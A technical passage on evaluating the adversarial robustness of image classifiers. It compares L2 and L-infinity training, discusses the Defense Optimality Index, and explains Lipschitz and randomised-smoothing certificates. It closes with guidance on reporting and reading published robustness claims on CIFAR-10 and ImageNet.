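The transformers and WideResNets also differed in how they were trained. The transformers used another optimiser, Lion, with which a WideResNet gained only 0.1 points under L-infinity. They also used a different setting for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that combines the loss on the clean image with β times the disagreement between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 on the smaller transformer in L-infinity tests, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%, although a larger β should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.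 Wang and colleagues had found that a β of 5 worked best for WideResNets, so a fair comparison requires tuning β for each architecture.

Gaining the last fraction of a point takes much more training time. Based on the training speeds that Wu and colleagues report, the 85.40% model took under three hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, and the 86.06% model took about 26 hours.

### Training against one norm and testing with another

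The L2 leaderboard includes only models whose developers wanted L2 robustness. Scionis and colleagues also ran L2 attacks on models trained for other norms. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under their 12,000-query attack combinations. L0 is the number of pixels changed.

| Network | Trained against | L2 limit of 0.5 | L-infinity limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | L2 | 70.4% | 30.1% |
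| ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-18, helper-based | L2 | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-18, helper-based | L-infinity | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Another model | L1 | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Another model | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Another model | L0 | 7.4% | 0.0% |

In both matched pairs, the model trained against L-infinity perturbations scored about 12 points lower on the L2 test than the one trained against L2 perturbations. For the ResNet-50 pair, nearly 4 points of that gap existed before the attack. RobustBench lists clean accuracies of 90.83% for the L2 version and 87.03% for the L-infinity version.

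All four L2-trained models in the study scored higher on the L2 test than any of the twelve L-infinity-trained models, though the smallest gap was only 0.1 points. The best of those twelve, a network by Wang and colleagues, scored 70.3%. Although it used the newer generator, it only matched a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained for L2 in 2019. Wang and colleagues' own L2-trained networks score more than 83% on the full test set.

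The model trained against three norms was less robust under L2 than most of the models trained against a single norm. It was more robust under L1, with 40.3% accuracy at a limit of 12, compared with 27.1% for the L2-trained ResNet-50. The networks also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't show how much of the three-norm model's weakness under L2 comes from training against several norms.

All ten ImageNet models in the study were trained against L-infinity perturbations. At an L2 limit of 3.0, the five ResNets kept between 1.0% and 4.8% robust accuracy, while five newer designs, transformers or convolutional networks that borrow from them, kept between 15.5% and 31.3%. L-infinity accuracy was a poor guide to L2 accuracy in this study, since one ResNet and one transformer had 45.3% and 46.1% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255 but 4.8% and 25.6% under L2. Training against L2 perturbations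 can make up for an older architecture, since the L2-trained ResNet-50 in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests kept 28.3%.

Kang and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about L2 training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, networks trained against L2 attacks did only slightly worse under L-infinity attacks than networks trained against L-infinity, and they did better under every other kind of attack, including L1 and elastic distortion. The L-infinity result disagrees with the CIFAR-10 pairs above, where the gaps were 13 and 21 points.

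Differences in the perturbation limits probably explain much of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues' L2 limits were 77% of the largest L2 norm allowed by the L-infinity limits they compared them with. At the customary CIFAR-10 limits, the figure is only 29% (0.5 against 1.74), so Kang and colleagues' L2-trained networks had faced relatively much larger perturbations. At the customary ImageNet limits, it is 49% (3.0 against 6.1), which may be one reason why L-infinity training protects less well against the L2 test there than on CIFAR-10.

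### Rankings that change with the limit

The ranking of two models can change with the L2 limit, because their accuracy under attack falls at different rates as the limit grows. At a limit of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network scores 11 points higher than the model trained against three norms, but at larger limits it scores lower.

Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten L2 limits, and 17 of them moved by at least five places somewhere in that range. The ranking is less erratic than this suggests, for two reasons. As the limit shrinks to zero, the ranking approaches the ranking by clean accuracy, which nobody would expect to match the one at 0.5. The middle of the field is also crowded. At 0.5, the models in ninth and fourteenth place are 3.4 points apart, so a small change in one model's accuracy can move it five places.

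Some models still change rank considerably. The L1-trained model ranks fourteenth at an L2 size of 0.5, but third by the average size of the L2 perturbation that fools it. Its curve starts lower than many others but falls more slowly, so a test at 0.5 alone would miss its robustness to larger perturbations.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that avoids choosing a limit. Write d(x; f) for the smallest perturbation that their attacks find for image x on model f. For each image, they take the largest such distance over all the models in a pool M:

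$$d_{\text{def}}(x)=\max_{f\in M} d(x;f).$$

The curve for these distances, the defence frontier, belongs to an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{A_f}{A_{\text{def}}}=\frac{\sum_x d(x;f)}{\sum_x d_{\text{def}}(x)}.$$

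The second form holds because the area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance. The denominator is the same for every model in the pool, so ranking models by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance.

An example with four images shows what the index rewards:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Sum | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 68% |
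| Model B | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 79% |
| Frontier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 100% |

With perturbations limited to an L2 size of 0.5, model A classifies all four images correctly and model B classifies two correctly, yet B has the higher DOI. B's lead depends on the fourth image, whose distance is over three times the limit. If that distance were 1.1 instead of 1.6, A would lead 79% to 76%.

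In the real L2 results on CIFAR-10, the helper-based ResNet-18 trained against L2 comes first with a DOI of 82.0%, and the L1-trained model is third with 73.9%. The model trained against three norms narrowly passes Wang and colleagues' network, 60.4% to 59.5%. On ImageNet, the choice of score hardly affects the ranking. The DOI order matches the order at 3.0 except that two pairs of neighbours swap, and the models in each pair are within half a point of each other at 3.0.

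### The case for one stated limit

A fixed limit makes results comparable across years and research groups. RobustBench's stated purpose is to track progress across more than 3,000 papers, and it can compare a network from 2019 with one from 2023 because both were tested with the same attack at a limit of 0.5. A DOI, however, depends on the pool of models. Adding one very robust model would raise the frontier and lower every older model's score without changing their order. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool, which solves this problem as long as everyone uses it.

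A stated limit also defines what the attacker may do, so a claim of robustness can be refuted. A DOI of 82% includes no such limit, and the index rises as much when an image's distance increases from 2.0 to 2.1 as when it increases from 0.4 to 0.5. The increase from 2.0 to 2.1 is of little use to someone who expects only small perturbations.

Because the table uses a single limit of 0.5, developers train at 0.5, and a model with strengths elsewhere, like the L1-trained one, looks mediocre. Reporting the full curve solves this and still lets readers compare models at 0.5. If a single number is needed for the whole curve, the mean distance seems better than the DOI, since it ranks the models identically but is in L2 units and needs no pool.

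Sometimes one model's curve lies below another's at every limit, so the choice of limit doesn't affect which model ranks higher. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation by running only the 4,000-query attack on a new model and comparing its curve with an established model's curve from 12,000 queries. If the new model's curve is lower at every limit, they reject the model, since more queries could only lower its curve further. This takes a third of the queries. However, the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and an attack better suited to that model could still lower its curve enough to reverse the ranking.

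## Proving a lower limit on robustness

Attacks can only show that a model's robust accuracy is no higher than some figure. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label, gives a limit from the other side. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof holds up to ε. For any one model,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

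Suppose a proof rules out adversarial examples for an image up to an L2 size of 0.3, and an attack finds one at 0.5. The image counts as robust at a limit of 0.3 and as a failure at 0.5, but whether it is robust at 0.4 is unknown.

Exact proofs are infeasible for large networks, so practical methods prove a radius that may be smaller than the true minimum distance. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), randomised smoothing and networks with a limited Lipschitz constant currently give the best L2 results.

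### The Lipschitz certificate

A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of L2 size r to the image never moves the vector of logits by more than L·r. Write a for the change in the logits. The lead of the top class y over another class j changes by $a_y-a_j$, which is the dot product of a with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has norm √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

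$$|a_y-a_j|\le\sqrt2\,\|a\|_2\le\sqrt2\,L\,r .$$

The label therefore can't change as long as

$$r<\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1/√2, or 0.71. In the worst case, a perturbation of this size lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, a change of length 0.71 that makes them equal. If L = 10, the radius is only 0.07. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not change the radius, because L grows by the same factor.

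A large margin is evidence of robustness only if the Lipschitz constant L is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

Computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using the product would make the certified radius a quarter of what the true constant allows. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimated the constant separately in a small region around each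 image, and its mean certified radius was 6.14 times that from a trivial bound.

Most work in this family avoids the problem by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Developers also train these networks with losses that enlarge the margin, since a network with L = 1 and tiny margins would produce certificates that are correct but too small to be useful. After training, computing each certificate takes a single forward pass.

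The method doesn't suit transformers, because attention, their central operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The vision transformers with the highest L2 scores under attack therefore have no useful certificate of this kind.

### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing can start from any network. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This majority vote is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its label can't change within a radius of

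$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where p is a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate.

The proof is based on the worst network consistent with p, the share of noisy copies that get the top label. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If p is 90%, the network whose share falls fastest as the cloud shifts is linear, with a boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary lies 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, so the cloud has to move 1.28σ before the share drops to half. For any other network with the same p, the cloud has to move at least as far.

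For a linear network, the certified radius equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, that distance is 0.5. With σ = 0.5, this is one standard deviation of the noise, so 84% of noisy copies get the right label and the certified radius is 0.5.

### Samples, errors and what the proof covers

Nobody can compute the probability exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the top label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.866, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.55 instead of 0.64. Even when every copy gets the same label, the number of samples caps the radius:

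| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the class and 100,000 new ones to estimate p. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time, so the full CIFAR-10 test set needed about 42 hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification almost ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with an analytic approximation.

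At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even that risk unsuitable for security-critical uses. It hardly matters in a benchmark, because 0.1% is far smaller than the sampling error from using 1,000 test images. When the classifier gives all copies the same label, reducing the risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many samples.

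The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier's majority vote, so a prediction made by running the original network once has no guarantee. Each vote takes many forward passes, and the program abstains when the result is too close. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. A perturbation within the certified radius can't change the true majority but may be able to make the vote close enough that the program abstains.

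### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt, an architecture by Hu and colleagues, has the highest recent figures for Lipschitz networks. It mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image instead of using convolutions. BRONet, described in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), held the previous records. These papers state radii as 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The smoothing rows show Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on 500 images.

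| Data set | Model | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 0.42 | 52.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for larger radii | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
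| ImageNet | Smoothed ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed ResNet-50 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 beats a Lipschitz network from 2026 with two billion weights by about 15 points in certified accuracy and 16 in clean accuracy. Smoothing has also improved since 2019, mainly by using diffusion models to deal with the noise. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports gains over an earlier method of this type, the largest being 6.4 points at a radius of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports gains of 2.7 points at 0.75 and 3.8 at 1.0, and describes its results as the best at those radii. The advantage of Lipschitz networks is that their certificates are deterministic and require almost no extra computation.

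Extra training data helps substantially, as it does in adversarial training. Adding generated images to the training set raised one LipNeXt network's certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%.

The Lipschitz results on CIFAR-10 all cover perturbations smaller than the customary limit of 0.5. At that limit, LipNeXt's proven accuracy would be below 55.8%, while the best transformer keeps 86.06% accuracy under attack. The gap of more than 30 points doesn't measure how loose the proofs are, because the two figures come from different networks.

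### The gap on a single model

Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a medium-sized BRONet for which they also had certificates. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.1%.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 0.28 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 0.42 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the gap grew from about 7 points to about 16 and 15.

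The true robustness curve could lie anywhere between the certified curve and the attack curve, but it's probably much closer to the attack curve. Certified accuracy at 0.14 is almost the same as accuracy under attack at 0.28, so AutoAttack needs perturbations about twice as large as those the certificate rules out to lower accuracy to the same level. If the gap were entirely due to weak attacks, AutoAttack would be missing adversarial examples about half the size of those it finds, which seems unlikely.

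On Carlini, Katz and colleagues' tiny MNIST network, the attack's error averaged about 12%. The same error here would lower the true accuracy at 0.28 by about 2 points, out of a gap of 14. If the smallest perturbations were a third smaller than those the attack found, as in the worse cases on that network, the true accuracy at 0.28 would be 62.6% and weak attacks would account for half the gap. These estimates are only a guide, because that test used other norms and a very different network.

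BRONet should also be fairly easy to attack well. Its Lipschitz constant rules out the sudden jumps in the logits that defeated gradient attacks on k-Winners-Take-All. None of the margins that Lai and colleagues plotted exceeded 2.0, so cross-entropy would not vanish as it did on distilled networks. Gradient attacks could still get stuck in local maxima.

The proof assumes that the margin shrinks at the fastest rate L allows from the image to the boundary. In real networks the margin changes more slowly over most of that path, and the difference adds up with distance, which would explain why the gap widens. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives a related reason: a small change to the image can't produce every change in the output that L would allow.

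For smoothing, the radius is the largest provable from p alone, because a linear network with the same p would fail just beyond it. Proving a larger radius requires more information about the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) added the Lipschitz constant of a CIFAR-10 network to the calculation. This brought the certified curve closer to accuracy under PGD, so part of the gap between them came from the proof. But the adjusted curve was an approximation, not a guarantee, and the paper acknowledges that the attack should ideally have targeted the smoothed classifier directly.

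A second source of looseness is easier to remove. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) covers the worst case, in which every vote not cast for the top class goes to one rival. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, this formula gives a radius of 0.13 at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues' general formula, $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, uses both probabilities and gives 0.38, but it also requires an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's probability.

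If an attack finds an adversarial example inside a certified radius, the proof or the program is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn about the power method, a common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant L. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and every certified radius too large.

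### When to ask for a certificate

A certificate is useful when a claim has to hold against attacks that don't exist yet, or when a defence makes attack results hard to trust. It's most informative at small limits. The certificate and AutoAttack together place BRONet's robust accuracy within a 6-point range at an L2 limit of 0.14, but the range grows to 22 points at 0.42, which is too wide to rank most models.

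The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unchanged images correctly, about 4 points below the best adversarially trained transformer. On ImageNet it reaches 57.0% at best, while an ordinary transformer used in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reaches 81.35%. Few users would accept 24 points more errors on ordinary photographs in exchange for a guarantee at 0.14, a twentieth of the customary ImageNet limit. Smoothing gives larger radii, but even 100 copies per prediction take 100 times the computation, which may be acceptable for a few medical scans a day but not for a service that labels millions of photographs.

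Certifying a trained network that wasn't designed for certification is rarely practical. Multiplying its layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a certified radius close to zero, and randomized smoothing would certify the smoothed classifier, not the original network. A certified accuracy near zero doesn't show that the network is weak, because the proof can fail on images that have no adversarial example within the L2 limit.

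## A complete evaluation and how to read a published claim

Two of the networks that Scionis and colleagues tested in July 2026 illustrate what an evaluator should do when different attacks give similar robust accuracies and when they don't. The table shows each network's robust accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack and under the study's combinations of minimum-distance attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network, L2 limit 0.5 | ImageNet network, L2 limit 3.0 |
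|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.3% (6,918 queries per image) | 20.3% (2,204 queries per image) |
| Combination, 4,000 queries | 70.5% | 16.8% |
| Combination, 8,000 queries | 70.4% | 15.7% |
| Combination, 12,000 queries | 70.4% | 15.5% |

### When the attacks agree

The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations. Each image counts for 0.1 percentage points, so the network still classified 703 images correctly under AutoAttack and 704 under the largest combination.

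AutoAttack mostly searches within a fixed limit, while the largest combination looks for the smallest perturbation and uses three quarters of its queries on PDGD and ALMA, which AutoAttack doesn't include. Because the two methods search differently, they would probably have missed different numbers of images if many of the surviving images had adversarial examples within the limit. Their totals differ by one image, so further searching is unlikely to lower the score much.

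The results at the three budgets aren't independent evidence, because each combination contains the smaller ones. Scionis and colleagues also used this network when they decided how to divide the queries, and both methods include forms of APGD. Even with similar totals, the two methods can succeed on different images, so fewer than 703 images may survive both.

In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues list a lower figure, 69.24% on all 10,000 test images, for a ResNet-50 from the same software library, almost certainly the same network. Sampling error easily accounts for the 1.06-point gap. The standard error for 1,000 images drawn from these 10,000 is about 1.4 points, so a random sample would miss the full figure by at least 1.06 points about 44% of the time. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) also reports 70.3% on 1,000 images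 for this library's ResNet-50.

A gap of about the same size can have a different cause. The network's developers had reported 70.11%, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that AutoAttack lowered this by 0.87 points. If both figures come from the full test set, the gap is due to a stronger attack, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

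### When the score keeps falling

The ImageNet network gets its robustness from a penalty on large gradients of the loss with respect to the image. AutoAttack left 203 images correctly classified, while the combinations left 168, 157 and 155. At least 48 of the 203 images, nearly a quarter, therefore had an adversarial example within the limit that AutoAttack missed.

AutoAttack uses nearly 10,000 queries on each image that survives. The smallest combination used 4,000 and still succeeded on at least 35 of those images, so AutoAttack failed because of the kind of search it uses rather than a lack of queries.

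This network's lower score under the largest L2 combination than under AutoAttack seems more likely to come from a lack of training against L2 perturbations than from a training method that hides the gradients. Under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, its scores are nearly the same (53.9% under AutoAttack and 54.1% under the largest combination). Four other ImageNet networks of recent design, also not trained against L2 perturbations, scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower under the largest L2 combination than under AutoAttack.

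The second 4,000 queries fooled the network on 11 more images and the third 4,000 on two more. This slowdown is partly due to the algorithm that chose the combinations, which adds the most productive runs first. The largest combination's optimality score is only 98.4% here, compared with 99.9% on the ResNet-50, so the study's full pool of attacks found smaller perturbations for some images. The evaluator can report that robust accuracy on these images is at most 15.5%, but shouldn't treat that figure as final.

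The next step is to try a different kind of attack on the 155 surviving images. Square Attack would add at most 775,000 queries to the 12 million that the largest combination used on all 1,000 images.

### Comparing results image by image

The attacks used the same images, and the drop from 16.8% to 15.7% consists of 11 adversarial examples that anyone can check. No statistical test is needed to show that the score on these images fell. Treating the two scores as results from separate samples would give their difference a standard error of 1.6 points, which would make the drop of 1.1 points look like chance.

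Statistics matter when the evaluator wants to know how large the difference would be on other images. Let b be the number of images on which only the first attack succeeds, c the number on which only the second succeeds, and n the number of images. The second attack lowers accuracy by (c − b)/n more than the first, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

From 4,000 to 8,000 queries, b is 0 because the larger combination keeps every earlier success, and c is 11. This gives a standard error of 0.33 points, less than a third of the drop.

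For AutoAttack and the largest combination, the published totals show only that c − b is 48. Here are two possibilities:

| Only AutoAttack succeeds (b) | Only the combination succeeds (c) | Images surviving both | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 155 | 0.7 points |
| 30 | 78 | 125 | 1.0 points |

In the second case, robust accuracy would be at most 12.5%, three points below either method's result. An evaluator with the result for each image can compute this immediately.

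The same formula works for two models under one attack if b and c are the numbers of images that only the first model and only the second model withstand. Under AutoAttack, the study's L2-trained ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 77.1% on these 1,000 images, compared with 76.15% on RobustBench. Its lead over the ResNet-50 is 6.8 points on the sample and 6.9 on the full test set, so the sample seems slightly easier than average for both CIFAR-10 networks.

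### What to put in the report

This table uses the ResNet-50 as an example. The entries for the model file, the per-image results and the checks describe what an evaluator should supply.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box, any wrong label counts, L2 norm of at most 0.5, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Model | L2-trained ResNet-50, with the library version, file name and file hash, and normalisation inside the model |
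| Images | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with their index numbers and the number correct before the attack |
| Attacks | ALMA, PDGD, and minimum-distance APGD with cross-entropy and DLR, from AdvLib or the study's own code, with version numbers and all settings |
| Restarts and targets | Up to five random restarts and nine target classes, depending on the attack |
| Seeds | 42 for the main runs, 43 to 47 for the restarts |
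| Queries | 12,000 per image: 3,300 for main runs, 4,000 for restarts and 4,700 for targeted runs |
| Per-image results | Smallest distance found, the attack that found it and the wrong label, with the perturbed images saved |
| Curve | Robust accuracy at every limit until it reaches 0, with the value at 0.5 marked |
| Checks | Each diagnostic check and its result, including failures |

The model entry needs more than a paper's name, because one paper can include several networks. RobustBench lists two ImageNet networks from the paper behind the gradient-penalty model, with L-infinity robust accuracies of 53.82% and 51.56%. Both figures come from the fixed set of 5,000 images that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes as the standard. Scionis and colleagues measured 53.9% on 1,000 images, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Their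 result is closer to the first network's accuracy but doesn't rule out the second network.

Giving the exact number of images classified correctly before the attack helps a reader identify the model. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports that the vision transformer XCiT-S12 classified 9,006 of 10,000 images correctly, which matches RobustBench's clean accuracy of 90.06%.

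RobustBench's record for each model includes the architecture, the perturbation limit, any extra training data, the developers' claimed score and AutoAttack's score. For one L-infinity network, these two scores are 58% and 53.42%. The sample record has no fields for seeds, query counts or per-image distances, so a reader can't use it to make the comparisons above.

A report should also state in advance what a failed check means. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention networks, any one of four failures blocks the robustness claim:

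- PGD with a limit 20 times the tested one doesn't fool the model.
- A gradient-free attack reaches a higher loss than PGD.
- The highest loss found falls as the limit grows.
- A random perturbation does at least as well as PGD.

All 50 rows of results passed the checks. But the third check can't fail, because the study reuses every perturbation found at a smaller limit at the larger limits. Without that step, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 separate tests. The checks for each row also used only one image, so they could easily miss a problem that affects only some images.

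### Reading a published claim

A reader can sometimes tell from the threat model that a claim isn't about minimum distance. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that its defence outperforms other randomised defences in L2 tests with three score-based attacks, at limits of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. Rescaling the logits makes the scores harder for an attacker to use but leaves every minimum distance unchanged, so the results show only how well the defence slows an attacker who sees only the model's scores.

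Checking a score against its original source also helps. Bunzel gives 87.28% for an L2-trained MeanSparse network, which would be the highest figure at this limit, but RobustBench lists 84.33%. The higher figure may come from running AutoAttack without the stand-in gradient that lowered the scores of other MeanSparse networks.

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) train a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, an embedding, and gives it the label of the nearest prototype, an example image for each class. Suppose the nearest correct prototype is 0.1 away in the embedding space and the nearest wrong one is 0.3 away. The label can't change until the embedding has moved by at least half the difference, or 0.1. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the image must move by at least 0.1/L. Their training method adds noise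 to each image and penalises the network when the embedding moves more than 0.032 times as far as the image. If that limit always held, the certified radius in this example would be 3.1.

Much of the evaluation is careful. Khan and colleagues measure perturbations in original pixel units and run Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 and 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c. They compare three kinds of classifier with and without the new training, using the same network architecture on each data set, which helps to separate the effect of the training from that of the classifier type. They also disclose that they initially included the training penalty in the loss under attack, which made the models look much more robust than they were.

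They state that the robustness is not certified. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 violated the limit of 0.032. The true Lipschitz constant is probably much larger than these samples suggest. On MNIST, the embedding moved 0.028 times as far as the image on average, but that average is over random directions. The embedding has 16 numbers and the image has 784, so if the network is roughly linear over this range, most of the random noise has no effect on the embedding. In the most sensitive direction, the embedding would then move at least √(784/16) = 7 times as far as the average, or about 0.2 times as far as the image. The radius in the example would shrink from 3.1 to 0.5 or less.

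The theorem is about L2 distance, but the paper's robustness curves and its headline figure, 52.9% accuracy on MNIST at a limit of 0.20, are for L-infinity. The L2 evidence consists of mean distances under Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the prototype classifier, these are:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.387 | 0.414 |

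A mean distance gives much less information than a curve, but it does set an upper limit on robust accuracy. Distances can't be negative, so if they average 0.194 on CIFAR-10, at most 0.194/0.5, or 39%, of the images can have a distance above 0.5. Every L2-trained model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of at least 66% at 0.5. A reader also needs to know whether the mean counts images as zeros if the model misclassified them before any perturbation, since this was true of about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images.

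The increase on MNIST, from 1.57 to 2.93, is large, but it was measured only with Carlini and Wagner's attack. On Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, that attack's median distance was nearly three times what another attack found. Part of the increase could therefore come from the new training making the attack less effective.

The scores come from five-fold cross-validation on the training set, so they aren't directly comparable with results on the standard test sets. Khan and colleagues also chose the training settings on part of the same data, which may have inflated the scores slightly. They note that the increase on Imagenette is within one standard deviation across the folds. Both versions of the model used the same folds, so comparing them fold by fold would be a more sensitive test.

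Lipschitz training nearly doubled the distance that one attack needed on MNIST and made no measurable difference on CIFAR-10, a narrower result than the theorem might suggest. Running DDN and a label-only attack on the MNIST models, and keeping the smallest distance for each image, would show how much of the increase is real.
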